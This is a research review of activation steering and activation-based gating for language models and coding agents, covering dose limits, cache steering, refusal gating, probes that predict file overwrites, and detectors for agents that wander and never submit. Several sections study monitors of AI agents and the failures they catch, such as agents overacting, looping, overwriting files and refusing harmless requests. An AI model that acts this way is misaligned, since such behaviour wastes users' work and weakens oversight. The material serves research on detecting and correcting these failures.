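A strong single push is only useful if the model can take it. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, needed to know this for a study of why the same vector works on some inputs and fails on others. For each choice of positions they raised the dose until most outputs became corrupt, meaning nonsense, heavy repetition or broken symbols:

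| Steered positions | Gemma-2B-IT | LLaMA2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token only | 50 | 80 |
| All generated tokens | 50 | 80 |
| All prompt tokens | 5 | 5 |
| All prompt and generated tokens | 3 | 3 |

The highest tolerable dose when steering only the last prompt token is about 17 times the highest tolerable dose when steering all tokens in Gemma, and 27 times in LLaMA2. The eightfold increase in the worked example would be within both limits.

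The second row shows that the number of steered positions doesn't alone determine whether steering is safe. The models tolerated as much steering on every generated token as on one prompt token. They didn't tolerate steering on the whole prompt, perhaps because it distorts the question that every later token depends on. The outputs were at most 32 tokens long, so repetition had little time to develop. In the 20-turn conversations that Xenos and colleagues ran, fluency kept falling long after the first replies.

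Yap found that his autonomy vector had no effect when he added it only at generated tokens, but he tried only doses of 1 and 2, the range that worked when he also steered the prompt. The table suggests that steering generated tokens alone may need a much larger dose, if his model resembles the two models in the table. Nobody has tested this on his agent.

### Fewer pushes, spread out at random

Prefix Steering changes both the number and the position of the steered tokens. Random steering separates the two by steering fewer tokens but spreading them over the text. In *A Coin Flip Per Token*, each token independently receives the steering vector with probability p. The experiments used LLaMA-3.1-8B and Gemma-2 2B, with vectors meant to reduce toxicity or to make the text express fear or sadness. The steering strength was fixed at the value that suited steering every token.

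On LLaMA, steering half the tokens kept over 95% of the full reduction in toxicity. If every steered token contributed equally, steering half of them would give half the effect, so many of the interventions were evidently redundant. The emotion results were weaker, since keeping over 75% of the full effect required p = 0.7, which is hardly better than proportional.

Fluency also declined as p rose. On Gemma, in the toxicity task, both perplexity and repetition increased as more tokens received the vector. These results probably understate the decline, because every steering method in the study was used with a penalty on repeated words and limits on how far the activations could move. The best dose rose as p fell, which matches the direction of the trade-off in Zhu and Zhu's formula.

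A second method in the same study steers only the first 32 or 64 tokens, and decides once per response, with probability p, whether to steer at all. For fear on LLaMA at p = 0.5, random steering produced roughly twice the gain of the 32-token window, but the window method left half of all responses unsteered. If those responses gained nothing, the others gained about as much from steering the first 32 tokens as from randomly steering half of all tokens.

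Steering randomly chosen tokens can show whether steering every token is redundant, but it provides little evidence about whether the effect persists after steering stops. When each token is steered with probability 0.5, the next steered token is on average two tokens away, so the model rarely generates many tokens in a row without steering.

### More pushes can mean more damage

Redundant pushes make matters worse when the vector doesn't reliably help, though they would be harmless if they only repeated a good correction. Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) studied this in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, using a setting small enough to search thoroughly. They trained a 3-million-parameter model from scratch on ChainSearch, an arithmetic puzzle in which the player combines six given numbers to reach a target.

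In one puzzle, the numbers are 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75, and the target is 425. Multiplying 6 by 75 gives 450, which leads to a dead end. The model then has to write a marker for going back and try something else, such as 10 × 50 = 500 and 500 − 75 = 425. The researchers can compute after every step whether the target is still within reach.

Simple probes could predict from the model's activations whether a solution would succeed. Their area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, reached about 0.94 by the end of the solution. Nwadike and colleagues then tried to steer the model toward correct solutions, using directions from the probes, from contrastive activation addition, and from an optimiser that directly searched for a vector that made correct answers more likely.

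None of these directions reliably helped. In tests on 256 problems, steering attention heads corrected at most 5 wrong answers. Contrastive activation addition corrected 5 but made 4 correct answers wrong, the optimised vector fixed 5 and broke 3, and a probe vector applied to all 22 heads fixed 3 and broke 7.

They then varied how often they steered, using 512 problems. Single steering acted once, before the first arithmetic step, repeated steering acted before every step, and multipoint steering also acted after each new or restored state. More frequent steering changed more outcomes, and the additional changes were mainly for the worse. Multipoint steering produced the largest increases in damage.

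Results from such a small model, trained on one puzzle, can't establish what happens in a large agent. The vectors also failed when applied only once, so the experiment doesn't compare an effective brief correction with an effective continuous one. It is still evidence against applying a weak correction more often. A developer who sees a correction turn a few failures into successes should also count the successes it turned into failures before increasing the frequency.

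### Editing the cache once

Prefix Steering alters an activation, and the model computes the cache entries from it. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues, 2025) instead edits the cache directly. The model first reads the prompt normally. Then, at every layer, the method adds one vector to the stored keys of the prompt's last token and another to its stored values. The model generates the response without further intervention.

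The vectors were meant to make small models reason step by step. They came from pairs of prompts with worked examples, where one prompt in each pair included the reasoning and the other gave only the answers.

The argument for editing the cache is that one can edit all layers at once without the edits compounding at the edited token, because a stored key or value doesn't pass through the higher layers again. By contrast, a vector added to h at layer 10 passes through every layer above it, so vectors added at layers 11 and 12 act on activations that have already changed. Later tokens do read the edited cache entries, which changes their own activations, so the intervention still affects the text that follows.

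Belitsky and colleagues tested six models, from 360 million to 8 billion parameters, on four reasoning benchmarks. These are the numbers of models, out of six, on which cache steering scored higher than each alternative when the model always chose its most likely token:

| Benchmark | Higher than no steering | Higher than activation steering | Higher than a prompt to reason step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
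| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 5 | 5 | 2 |

Cache steering beat activation steering in 19 of 24 comparisons, but 12 of those 19 margins were below two percentage points. Asking the model to reason step by step did about as well overall as cache steering. Results were weakest on GSM8K, where problems take several steps to solve. Cache steering lowered Llama-3.2-3B's score there from 68.5% to 67.2%. Activation steering produced the one large gain on GSM8K, raising Qwen2-0.5B from 17.4% to 23.8%, while cache steering raised it to 18.0%.

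The intervention changed only the cache. It did not alter the prompt's text or steer any generated tokens, so changes to cache entries can redirect a response. This does not establish whether those entries continue to affect the response as it gets longer.

### What carries the effect forward

Zhu and Zhu offer two explanations for why the effect of steering can continue after the steering stops. The first is that steering changes an internal state, something like a belief or a plan, which the model keeps in its activations and reads back later through the cache. The second is that steering changes the first few words of the text, and the model then continues in a way that fits them. Their experiments don't distinguish between the two explanations.

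In the refusal example, the text already written is enough to explain the rest of the response, since an unsteered model would probably also refuse after "Sorry, I cannot". The format tasks are harder to explain this way, because the early reasoning does not have to mention the answer's format. It might still indicate the format indirectly, for instance if the model announces a plan or adopts a writing style in which a plain final line is natural.

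Separating the explanations requires keeping the text and removing the steering. If the model's predictions stay the same, the effect came from the text, and if they revert, it came from the altered cache entries. Vitenko (2026) ran a test of this kind in *VERS* while studying how to shorten the reasoning of Qwen3-1.7B.

Reasoning models often stop to doubt a result, in a paragraph that begins with "Wait" or "But". VERS is a method for making the model continue instead. Vitenko used one model to turn an activation into a written description and another to turn a description back into an activation. He edited the description, replacing the prediction of a coming doubt with the prediction of an ordinary next step. The steering vector is the difference between the activations rebuilt from the original and edited descriptions.

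He first tried pushing h once, at a single paragraph break, with a vector a quarter as long as h. At 200 breaks where the model had been about to doubt, the share of continuations that opened with doubt fell from 96.5% to 74.2%. The opposite edit, at 200 breaks before ordinary paragraphs, raised that share from 8.8% to 35.1%. Random vectors of the same length left the shares at 94.1% and 6.5%. So a push at one token changed how likely the model was to doubt next, and the effect depended on the vector's direction.

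The full method adds an averaged vector at paragraph breaks throughout the reasoning. On the GSM8K test, it cut the number of generated tokens by 45.8% and lowered accuracy by 0.82 percentage points. On the harder MATH-500, it cut tokens by 31.3% and lowered accuracy by 3.05 points. In an earlier test, it suppressed 99 to 100% of the detected doubt from the first paragraph to the fiftieth. Because the vector was added again at every paragraph break, this result isn't evidence that the effect of a single addition persists.

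The evidence on persistence comes from the replay. Vitenko ran 789 answers written under steering, 1.93 million tokens in all, through the model twice. The tokens were identical in both runs, but he applied the vector at the same breaks as before in one and left it out in the other. He then compared the probability the model assigned to each token in the two runs.

The vector changed the probability of the token immediately after a steered break by a median factor of 793. Steering could affect all other tokens only through the cache, and their probabilities changed by a median factor of 1.00. The factor was between 0.8 and 1.2 for 99.1% of these tokens and above 10 for only 30 of 1.9 million.

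In this case, the altered cache entries had very little effect once the text was fixed. Steering changed how the next paragraph began, and those words then shaped the rest of the response. This favours the second explanation. It also supplies the control missing from the 20-turn conversations, though only for sparse steering. Vitenko steered at about 36 breaks per answer, so the result may not hold when every cache entry carries the vector.

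The first explanation could still hold for other behaviours, for three reasons. First, the vector in VERS concerns the next paragraph, so the cache had no distant plan to hold. Second, Vitenko added the vector about 70% of the way up the model, which leaves the cache entries of all the lower layers unchanged. Third, an average over two million tokens can hide a few important ones. The 0.9% outside the narrow band amount to about 17,000 tokens, or 22 per answer, and the difference between a boxed and a plain answer may depend on a single token.

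The obvious next test is to replay Zhu and Zhu's format answers by keeping the reasoning that the model wrote after a one-token push, recomputing the cache without the push, and measuring the probability of `\boxed{}` at the start of the final answer. If the probability returns to its unsteered level, an internal state carried the format across the reasoning. If it stays at its steered level, something in the text carried the format. The result could differ between architectures. In Yap's model, a push could linger in the running summary that most layers keep, in ways that a replay on Qwen3-1.7B wouldn't detect.

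### From one response to an agent run

Nearly all of this evidence comes from single responses. The longest are mathematical solutions of thousands of tokens, which the model writes without interruption. An agent's run instead alternates between the model's own words and tool results. After a 3,000-token test log, a few steered words from the previous turn are a small part of the context, and the agent may take a different direction because of what is in the log.

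If steering a few tokens affects the rest of a response mainly through the text it produces, the most promising corrections are those that immediately produce a decision. For the agent that keeps rerunning passing tests, steering ten tokens only has to change the next tool call from "run tests" to "submit". The run then ends, so the effect doesn't have to persist. With a correction such as "stop asking the user needless questions", the agent faces the same choice after every tool result, and the first good choice may not influence the fifth.

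Whether a correction lasts also depends on what carries it. A correction carried by text survives when a server recomputes the cache, but it may be lost when the scaffold summarises the conversation to shorten it.

Finding out why an injection fails, as it did with wandering agents in *Modality Matters*, would require recording the tool call immediately after it. If that call doesn't change, the problem is the vector, the layer or the dose. If the call changes but the agent is back in its loop two turns later, the injection worked and its effect didn't last.

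## Deciding when to intervene from the model's internal state

For the agent that keeps rerunning passing tests, a useful gate would stay closed while the bug remains and open once the tests have passed. An internal gate computes that decision from h, the activations that steering changes, so it can open before the agent writes its next tool call and doesn't require a rule for recognizing a loop in text. It does require a direction or probe that tracks the right condition, in this case whether the tests have passed. The best-known early gate tracked the topic of the user's request.

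### A gate that opens and stays open

*Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) introduced conditional activation steering (CAST) to stop refusal vectors from making chat models refuse harmless requests along with harmful ones. When steered with such a vector, for example, Qwen 1.5 Chat 1.8B declined to name two countries that use the euro.

CAST adds a second vector. The behaviour vector v is the ordinary steering vector, in this case for refusal. The condition vector c represents a class of prompts, such as harmful requests. At a chosen layer, CAST projects h onto c and computes the cosine similarity between h and the projection, which depends only on the angle between h and c. The update is

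h ← h + f(sim(h, proj_c h))·α·v

where f is 1 if the similarity exceeds a threshold θ and 0 otherwise. (At some layers the condition corresponds to a low similarity, and CAST reverses the comparison.)

To build c for harmful requests, Lee and colleagues generated 4,050 harmful prompts across 45 categories and paired each with a harmless instruction. They averaged the activations over all the tokens of each prompt, centred these averages, and took the direction of greatest variance. They then used a grid search to choose the layer, the threshold, and whether to intervene above or below that threshold. They built the refusal vector from different text, the opening words of refusals and of compliant replies, so the method steers along a different direction from the one it uses to decide when to intervene.

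With the gate in place, the small Qwen model did attempt the euro question, although the first entry in its list of countries was the European Union, which is not a country. Developers can also combine conditions, for example to refuse anything that resembles hate speech or adult content. They can also invert a condition, for example to refuse everything except requests for legal advice.

Once its condition holds, CAST adds v in every later forward pass, with no rule for stopping. The general formula in *GAPS* instead recomputes the gate from the current h, so steering can stop when the condition no longer holds. Continued steering does little harm when the whole reply should be a refusal, though Prefix Steering suggests that steering a few tokens would often be enough. In an agent, a gate that opened at turn 8 and never closed would steer all the work that followed. A condition on the topic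 wouldn't detect the loop anyway, because the request is the same at turn 8 as at turn 1.

### Gates that open partway

With a threshold θ, a token that scores just above θ gets the same steering as one that scores far above it. DSAS avoids this by multiplying the steering strength by a probe's output. With a base strength of 10, a token that scores 0.95 is steered at 9.5, and one that scores 0.05 is steered at 0.5.

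The disadvantage of scaling the push by a probe's output is that the output rarely reaches zero. The looping agent had generated 1,400 tokens by the time its loop became visible. If the probe's output had averaged 0.05 over those tokens, DSAS would have applied as much total push as 70 tokens at full strength, compared with ten for the brief correction. A scaled gate can therefore still behave like weak always-on steering, unless the developer also sets the push to zero whenever the probe's output is below a threshold.

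GAPS, the method of Fereidouni and colleagues, gates each dimension of h separately. The single number g(h) becomes a list of numbers, and for dimension j the update is

hⱼ ← hⱼ + α·gⱼ(h)·vⱼ

Gating each dimension separately can leave alone those that don't need to change at a given token, but it also changes the steering direction. If v is (3, 4) and the two gates are 1 and 0.25, the applied vector is (3, 1), which points in a different direction from v. A comparison between GAPS and constant steering therefore tests the effect of direction as well as timing.

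### Spending the same budget on different tokens

Gates are hard to compare if one steers far more tokens than another, so *Right Token, Right Time* gives every gate the same budget p, the share of generated tokens it may steer. The study also introduces two gates.

The simpler gate, CFP, scores each token by its alignment with the target behaviour, s = h·u, where u is the steering direction, signed so that a higher s means closer alignment. It steers the token if s is at or below a threshold. The researchers tuned this threshold on separate text until the gate used exactly its budget.

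CFP has no memory, so a momentary dip and a long drift look the same to it. The other gate, CLABS, works more like a thermostat that also takes account of how long the room has been cold. It expresses s in standard deviations from its usual value and compares it with a target of 0.75:

eₜ = 0.75 − sₜ

ēₜ = 0.8·ēₜ₋₁ + 0.2·eₜ

pₜ = p₀ + 1.0·eₜ + 0.2·ēₜ

Here e is the current shortfall, ē is its running average over roughly the last five tokens, and pₜ is the probability of steering the token, clipped to between 0 and 1. The constant p₀ keeps the gate within its budget.

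The experiments used Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, with vectors to reduce toxicity or to induce fear or sadness. They compared CFP and CLABS with gates that steered random tokens or tokens where the model was uncertain about the next word. When the fewest tokens were steered, CFP and CLABS shifted the text two to three times as far as the random and uncertainty gates. The gap closed as more tokens were steered. With about half the tokens steered, CLABS achieved 89 to 92% of the full effect on the emotion tasks. Random steering also keeps much of its effect at that level, so choosing tokens well matters most when few are steered.

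Choosing well also protected quality. The researchers applied the toxicity vector to Gemma while it answered 200 ordinary instructions, and two AI judges compared each answer with an unsteered one:

| Tokens steered | Perplexity | Preferred to unsteered (GPT-5 mini) | Preferred to unsteered (Claude Sonnet 4.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0 | – | – |
| All | 41.2 | 43.2% | 44.9% |
| Half, at random | 30.2 | 50.1% | 52.3% |
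| Half, where the model is uncertain | 28.1 | 54.0% | 54.0% |
| Half, chosen by CFP | 24.5 | 57.1% | 56.4% |
| Half, chosen by CLABS | 23.9 | 56.2% | 55.6% |

Gating did not compensate for a vector that interfered with the task. When CFP and CLABS steered half the tokens with the fear vector, the judges preferred the unsteered answers to those from either method.

Most of the benefit comes from measuring the current token's shortfall in alignment. In a test on Gemma with half the tokens steered, toxicity fell by 0.12 when the gate ignored alignment, by 0.15 when it used only the running average, by 0.21 when it used only the current shortfall, and by 0.24 when it used both. The last two figures each have a standard deviation of 0.02 over three runs. The running average adds little, as the formula would predict, because a lasting shortfall of size e raises the steering probability by 1.2e,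 while one that switches sign at every token still moves it by about 1.02e.

The budgets are also less equal than they appear, because they count steered tokens and not the total push. After each push, the software limits the component of h along the steering direction to between 0 and 40. In Gemma the fear push is 30 units, so a token that starts at 2 moves the full 30, but a token that starts at 35 moves only 5. Gates that select tokens poorly aligned with the steering direction therefore move each steered token further, which is partly why selection is useful.

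A gate that measures alignment with the same direction it steers along creates a feedback loop, which could overshoot and oscillate. CLABS is provably stable if steering affects alignment linearly and the gains are small enough. At the paper's settings, the strictest condition is that steering one token must raise the next token's alignment by no more than φ standard deviations, where φ, a number below 1, is the share of the current alignment that carries over to the next token. This guarantee applies only to the simplified model, since real steering may not be linear.

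These texts were at most 256 tokens long, and none came from an agent. An agent drifts over turns. To average over a 200-token turn, CLABS would need to lower the weight from 0.2 to about 0.005. According to the stability analysis, a longer memory is safer but slower to respond, and a gate that takes a whole turn to respond loses much of the advantage of reading activations.

### Pulling a coding agent back into range

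*TACT* (Sui, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a gate for coding agents based on two ways they drift off course. An agent overthinks when it keeps reasoning about information it already has, and overacts when it keeps calling tools without taking in the latest results or looking for new evidence. The agent that alternates between viewing its fix and rerunning the passing tests is overacting.

Sui and colleagues labelled the steps of recorded runs as overthinking, overacting or calibrated. They found two directions in the activation h, which they call drift axes, each pointing from calibrated behaviour toward one of the two failures. A randomly chosen drifted step scores higher on its axis than a calibrated one about 90% of the time (area under the ROC curve about 0.9). During a new run, their method, TACT, projects each step's activation onto both axes and shifts it back toward calibrated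 behaviour if it has drifted.

*Optimistic Online Learning for Coding Agents with Aggregate Feedback* gives formulas for this, from an independent reimplementation on Qwen3.5-27B. At ten of the model's 64 layers, it computes a position z on each axis, in standard deviations from the mean of a calibration set. There are two versions of the correction:

Cap: z ← clip(z, −k, k)

Gate: z ← z + λ·(clip(z, −k, k) − z)

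The clip function leaves values between −k and k unchanged and moves any value outside that range to the nearer limit. If k is 2 and the agent is 3 standard deviations along the overacting axis, Cap moves it back to 2. Gate with λ = 0.5 moves it only to 2.5. With λ = 1.5, the best value in the original study, Gate moves it to 1.5, which is inside the limit. With λ = 1, Gate and Cap are identical.

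The size of the push therefore depends on how far the agent has drifted, and a step inside the limits gets no push. This avoids part of the problem Pinto found with fixed doses, although the limits still need calibrating on agent runs. TACT keeps correcting as long as the agent stays outside the limits, so it isn't a brief intervention.

Averaged over SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench 2.0 (a set of command-line tasks) and a third benchmark, TACT raised the share of solved tasks by 5.8 percentage points on Qwen3.5-27B and 4.8 points on Gemma-4-26B-A4B. It also cut the number of steps to a solution by up to 26%. The reimplementation found gains too:

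| Method | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 55.0% | 28.1% |
| Gate, fixed setting | 57.0% | 30.3% |
| Cap, fixed setting | 62.0% | 32.6% |
| Gate, setting chosen at every turn | 63.0% | 32.6% |
| Cap, setting chosen at every turn | 65.0% | 34.8% |

A second group got the method to work from the published description alone, which is encouraging, but the gains are only a few tasks. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks, so the 4.5-point gain for Cap with a fixed setting is four tasks. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, but every score reported for it is a whole percentage, which would be unlikely unless the study used a sample of tasks, such as 100. With a sample of that size, the 7-point gain would be seven tasks. The study gives no confidence intervals for these scores.

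The last two rows come from a learning algorithm that picks one of eight strengths or limits before every turn. It predicts where each option would put the agent relative to the limits, and corrects its estimates at the end of the task based on whether the agent succeeded. A simpler learner, which chose one setting per task from past results alone, did no better than a fixed setting with Cap (62.0% and 31.5%). So the activations seem to help in choosing how strongly to steer as well as whether to steer. The motivating example is weaker evidence. The agent solved at most two of four tasks at any one of five fixed strengths, although it solved three of them at one strength or another. With one run per combination, luck could easily produce that pattern.

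The reimplementation included no test of constant steering along the same two axes, so its gains could come mostly from the choice of axes, with the gate contributing little.

### Two probes and one push

Unlike drift, which has no clear starting point, a needless question begins at the token where the model commits to asking it. *Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026) used that starting point to test a brief gated correction in a very small environment.

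Each task consists of a one-line instruction, such as "Ship the Sam draft now", and a workspace of three items. The model must reply with a single line, either an action on one item or a question. Each instruction is used, with identical wording, in two versions of the task. The model should act in the version where exactly one item in the workspace matches, and ask in the version where the request is ambiguous. A rule-based overseer with access to the right answer labels each reply, and human annotators closely agreed with its labels (κ of 0.90 or more, where 1 is perfect agreement).

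Only 5 of 13 model families qualified, because a model had to ask a needless question on some clear requests and act on others without asking. Many models always asked, never asked or couldn't follow the format. Of those that qualified, Qwen2.5-3B asked on 84% of clear requests and Phi-4 on 36%.

Zavattari and colleagues trained two probes on h at the last token of the prompt, one to predict whether the model is about to ask a clarifying question and the other to predict whether the request is ambiguous. Both were almost perfect from the middle or late layers on. The researchers give this result little weight because, on Qwen, a classifier given only the contents of the prompt predicted the model's choice nearly as well. Changing h to see whether the decision changed was the more informative test.

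Let d be the behaviour probe's direction, with length 1. The intervention sets the component of h along d to a target value c and leaves everything perpendicular to d alone:

h ← h + (c − d·h)·d

The mild version sets c to the average for cases where the model acted. The strong version goes beyond that average by the whole distance between the two groups. If the needless questions average 6 along d and the actions average 2, the mild target is 2 and the strong target is −2. These are the shares of needless questions that turned into actions, on cases held out from training:

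| Model | Layer | Mild push | Strong push | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28 of 36 | 20% | 97% | 74 |
| Gemma-2-2b | 21 of 26 | 12% | 83% | 76 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 21 of 32 | 20% | 72% | 79 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 22 of 40 | 16% | 95% | 81 |
| Phi-4 | 22 of 40 | 75% | 100% | 24 |

Random directions changed no decisions at these layers, but this test used only the mild recipe. That recipe hardly moves h along a random direction, because the two groups have almost the same average there. No random push was as large as the strong one. The replies are better evidence that the strong push did more than disrupt the model. On Qwen, 95% of them acted on the correct one of three items.

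According to the ambiguity probe, h represented the request as clear in four of the five families, even when the model went on to ask about it. Setting that component to "clear" on Qwen removed at most 1 of 74 needless questions, and the two probes' directions were almost perpendicular. Better detection of ambiguity wouldn't help these models, because h already contains the information and the decision to ask doesn't depend on it. Phi-4, by contrast, asked needless questions about requests that its activations represented as less clear.

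The software intervenes only if one probe predicts that the request is clear and the other predicts that the model is about to ask a question. It then makes one projection, at the last prompt token, and the model writes the whole reply without further steering.

The researchers ran this on Qwen with 200 new scenarios in each of three repetitions. A simulated overseer watched some of the replies and corrected the failures it saw, so there are two counts:

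| Count | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All failures, no correction | 91 | 86 | 95 |
| All failures, gated push | 24 | 17 | 16 |
| Failures the overseer saw, no correction | 67 | 65 | 72 |
| Failures the overseer saw, gated push | 9 | 0 | 2 |
| Failures the overseer saw, prompt instruction | 80 | 66 | 82 |

The gated push removed 74 to 83% of all failures. Telling the model in the system prompt not to ask unnecessary questions increased failures, though by only one in the second run. This result comes from one instruction given to one 3-billion-parameter model. The overseer also monitors more closely after it detects a failure, which can exaggerate differences in the lower three rows.

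The model still asked most of the necessary questions, with a drop of two to four out of about 93 per run. It acted on ambiguous requests slightly more often, in 11, 8 and 9 cases instead of 8, 6 and 5. If the totals include these cases, they make up about half of the remaining failures. They are also the more serious half, because sending the wrong draft is worse than asking one unnecessary question.

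The same experiment on Gemma changed the interpretation. As a control, Zavattari and colleagues had built a "style" direction from two system prompts, one telling the model always to ask and the other never to ask. This direction was meant to capture the form of the reply, not the decision. On Qwen, a mild push along the style direction changed 5 of 74 decisions, compared with 15 for the behaviour direction. On Gemma, the style direction changed all 76 decisions, and the behaviour direction changed 9. With the gate in place, the style direction cut the overseer's workload on Gemma by 89%, compared with 63% for the behaviour direction. The two directions overlap considerably in Gemma, with a cosine of about 0.5, and hardly at all in Qwen.

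Since the supposedly irrelevant direction worked better, the researchers could no longer attribute their results to a special "asking" direction. The successful runs had the gate in common, and it opened on the same cases whichever direction the push followed. The researchers conclude that "selectivity lives in the gate", and advise developers to focus on the gate and try several directions for the push.

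This is plausible, but all the steering runs they compare used the gate. A direct test would apply the same push to every request and count how many necessary questions disappear. Their fine-tuning experiments offer some indirect support. When they trained the corrections into a band of Gemma's layers around the effective site, the model stopped asking questions, even on all 100 ambiguous requests. Training all the layers on the same corrections avoided this, so a permanently changed model can also learn when to apply the correction, but it doesn't always.

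In another test on Gemma, ten features from a sparse autoencoder predicted the question as well as the full probe did, but changing them altered only 7 of 78 decisions. Yap's risk vector had the same weakness. A developer can therefore choose an accurate signal for deciding when to intervene, and separately choose a direction that is effective at changing the model's decisions.

They also nearly used steering to correct a software bug. The first failure they picked was repeating a question the user had already answered, which three models did in 45 to 67% of episodes. In the two models they retested, the failure disappeared once the scaffold showed the agent its own earlier question. Scaffold bugs like this are worth checking for before training any probes.

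The environment suits a brief intervention unusually well because the decision comes at a known token, the reply is one line long, and there is no later turn where the old behavior could return. In a long run, the gate would have to check again after every tool result.

### A readable signal with no written reasoning

A gate for longer runs needs activations that are informative on real tool calls, and would be most useful where the text gives no warning. *Reading an impending file overwrite inside GLM-5.3-Flash*, by Sarfati for the interpretability company Goodfire, tested this. The model has 320 billion parameters, with 18 billion active per token, and it worked on real software issues from SWE-bench Verified using only a command line. Across 300 runs it made 7,914 calls, 546 of which changed or deleted a file that had existed when the run began.

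Even at the model's highest reasoning setting, 58% of the overwrites followed an empty reasoning block, so a monitor that relies on the model's reasoning would often have had no text to check.

Sarfati trained a linear probe on the activation at the token that opens a tool call, when the model has committed to using the tool but hasn't written any of the command. To make the test hard, he paired each overwrite with a harmless call of the same type. For example, he paired a Python script that changes a project file with one that doesn't. He trained the probe on eight code repositories and tested it on four others.

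The probe's area under the curve was 0.986 on 350 held-out calls and 0.978 on the 194 calls with no written reasoning. On the calls with written reasoning, the probe scored 0.994, compared with 0.893 for an AI judge that read the reasoning.

The matching was essential because a probe can score highly by detecting something much simpler than the behaviour of interest. In an earlier version of the experiment, the model also had a file-editing tool, and a probe scored 0.981. But knowing only which tool came next was enough to score 0.959, because nearly all overwrites used the editing tool.

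With a threshold set on the training repositories, the probe caught 166 of 177 overwrites and raised false alarms on 5 of 175 matched harmless calls. Most of the overwrites it missed were indirect, such as those made by a script that regenerates other files as a side effect. Most of the false alarms were attempted edits that failed. The probe seems to detect that the model is about to edit an existing file, while the labels are based on what happened on disk. It also flagged 24 of 40 edits to files that the agent had created itself, and a developer would have to decide whether those should count.

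There is little time to intervene. A similar probe scored 0.96 one token before its normal reading point, 0.92 four tokens before and 0.77 sixteen tokens before, on calls preceded by enough reasoning to test those positions. A gate built on this signal would have to open at the start of the tool call, before the model has written any of the command. That leaves enough time for a push lasting a few tokens, or for the scaffold to stop the call.

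Sarfati only read the activations and didn't try to change the model's behavior. He also had no forbidden overwrites to study, because the model followed instructions in all 2,110 calls across the 100 runs that prohibited changes to existing files. The probe therefore learned only from permitted edits, and forbidden ones might produce different activations.

Also, if forbidden overwrites are rare, most of the gate's interruptions would be false alarms. The probe flagged 1.7% of the calls from the read-only runs. At that rate, if one call in 1,000 were a forbidden overwrite, the gate would interrupt about 17 harmless calls for each overwrite it caught. That may be acceptable if the gate triggers a ten-token push that barely affects a harmless call, but it would not be if the gate ends the run.

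Predicting one command is also a much narrower task than predicting whether a whole run will fail, and probes can get that broader prediction wrong. Even for the single command, Sarfati recommends pairing the probe with a snapshot of the files or a write-protected copy of the project. The probe warns earlier, and comparing the files catches the indirect overwrites that the probe misses.

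## Deciding when to intervene from the agent's behaviour

A probe can read a model's activations accurately and still miss that a run is failing. caiovicentino trained a linear probe on the activations at layer 43 just before each tool call, and it separated successful runs from failed ones with an area under the curve of 0.934. But in the 20 "wandering" Qwen3.6-27B runs, in which the agent kept calling tools and never submitted, the probe's score stayed above 0.70 and ended at a median of 1.000, so a monitor using only the probe would have counted these runs as successes.

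*The Lever Is Late* (2026), a follow-up on the same 99 runs, offers a likely reason. The model's judgement that the task is done appears around layer 23, but its decision to call the finish tool appears only in about the last 12 of the 64 layers. At the decision point, the probability of calling that tool was 0.59 in successful runs and 0.07 in wandering ones. Layer 43 lies between the two, so a probe there can detect the judgement without detecting the decision.

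It is easy to detect from an agent's behaviour that it has not made a submission, but harder to distinguish an agent that is stuck from one that still has work to do.

### Tool-use entropy

Wandering agents narrow down to a few tools, and tool-use entropy puts a number on that. If pᵢ is the share of recent calls that went to tool i, then

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

With ten calls and four tools, the most even split is 3, 3, 2 and 2, which gives an entropy of 1.97 bits. Nine calls to one tool and one to another give 0.47 bits, and ten calls to the same tool give 0. The measure ignores arguments and wording, so an agent doesn't raise it by viewing slightly different lines each time.

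The score depends on how the scaffold divides up its tools. An agent that alternates between running tests and viewing files scores 1 bit, however long it continues, if those are separate tools, but 0 if it does both through the shell.

Vicentino tried six detectors on the 20 wandering runs and 40 successful ones, and then combined some of them:

| Detector | Wandering runs caught | Successful runs flagged |
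|---|---|---|
| Text, checked after the run | 35% | 0% |
| Text, as an early warning | 30% | 15% |
| Persistent statements that the work is complete | 10% | 5% |
| Disagreement between layers | 65% | 30% |
| Collapse of tool-use entropy | 55% | 5% |
| Stability of the activations | 15% | 5% |
| Text after the run, or entropy | 70% | 5% |
| Text after the run, or disagreement between layers | 80% | 30% |

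Vicentino expected stuck agents to keep repeating phrases such as "tests pass", but the third row shows that successful agents repeated them more persistently. The stuck agents were looping in their tool calls, which the text detectors didn't read.

The 70% and 5% come from finished runs. The forum post recommends this combination for terminating agents automatically, but lists its lead time as "post-hoc", which is too late for a gate. Software can compute entropy during a run, and *Modality Matters* used a live collapse in entropy to time the message that got more wandering agents to finish. However, a live gate may have quite different error rates. The signal is also much weaker early in a run. In *No Better Than Behavioral* (2026), another note on the same runs, entropy over the first ten calls had an area under the curve of 0.688, compared with 0.888 for the late detector.

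The samples are also very small. The 70% caught is 14 of 20 runs, with a 95% confidence interval of about 48% to 85%, and the 5% flagged is 2 of 40, with an interval of about 1% to 17%. Vicentino tried six designs on the same 20 runs, so the best one would probably do somewhat worse on new runs.

Wandering runs also had lower median entropy than successful runs in larger public datasets. In Qwen, the median for wandering runs was 0.41 times that for successful runs. The ratio was also 0.41 for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model (1,358 wandering and 488 successful runs), and it was 0.71 for GPT-5 (137 wandering and 664 successful runs). Vicentino wants others to replicate the exact match between Qwen and Llama before anyone calls it a discovery. These comparisons show that the groups differ on average, but not that entropy can be used to classify individual runs. For GPT-5 in particular, a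 ratio of 0.71 could leave a lot of overlap between the groups.

The difference did not appear on MALT, a collection of agent runs across more than 15 families of tasks from the evaluation organisation METR. Runs labelled as giving up had an entropy of 1.459, and successful runs had 1.449 (p = 0.81). Giving up is a different failure from wandering, and the agents' actions had little room to become less varied because they used only three kinds of call: shell, Python and submit.

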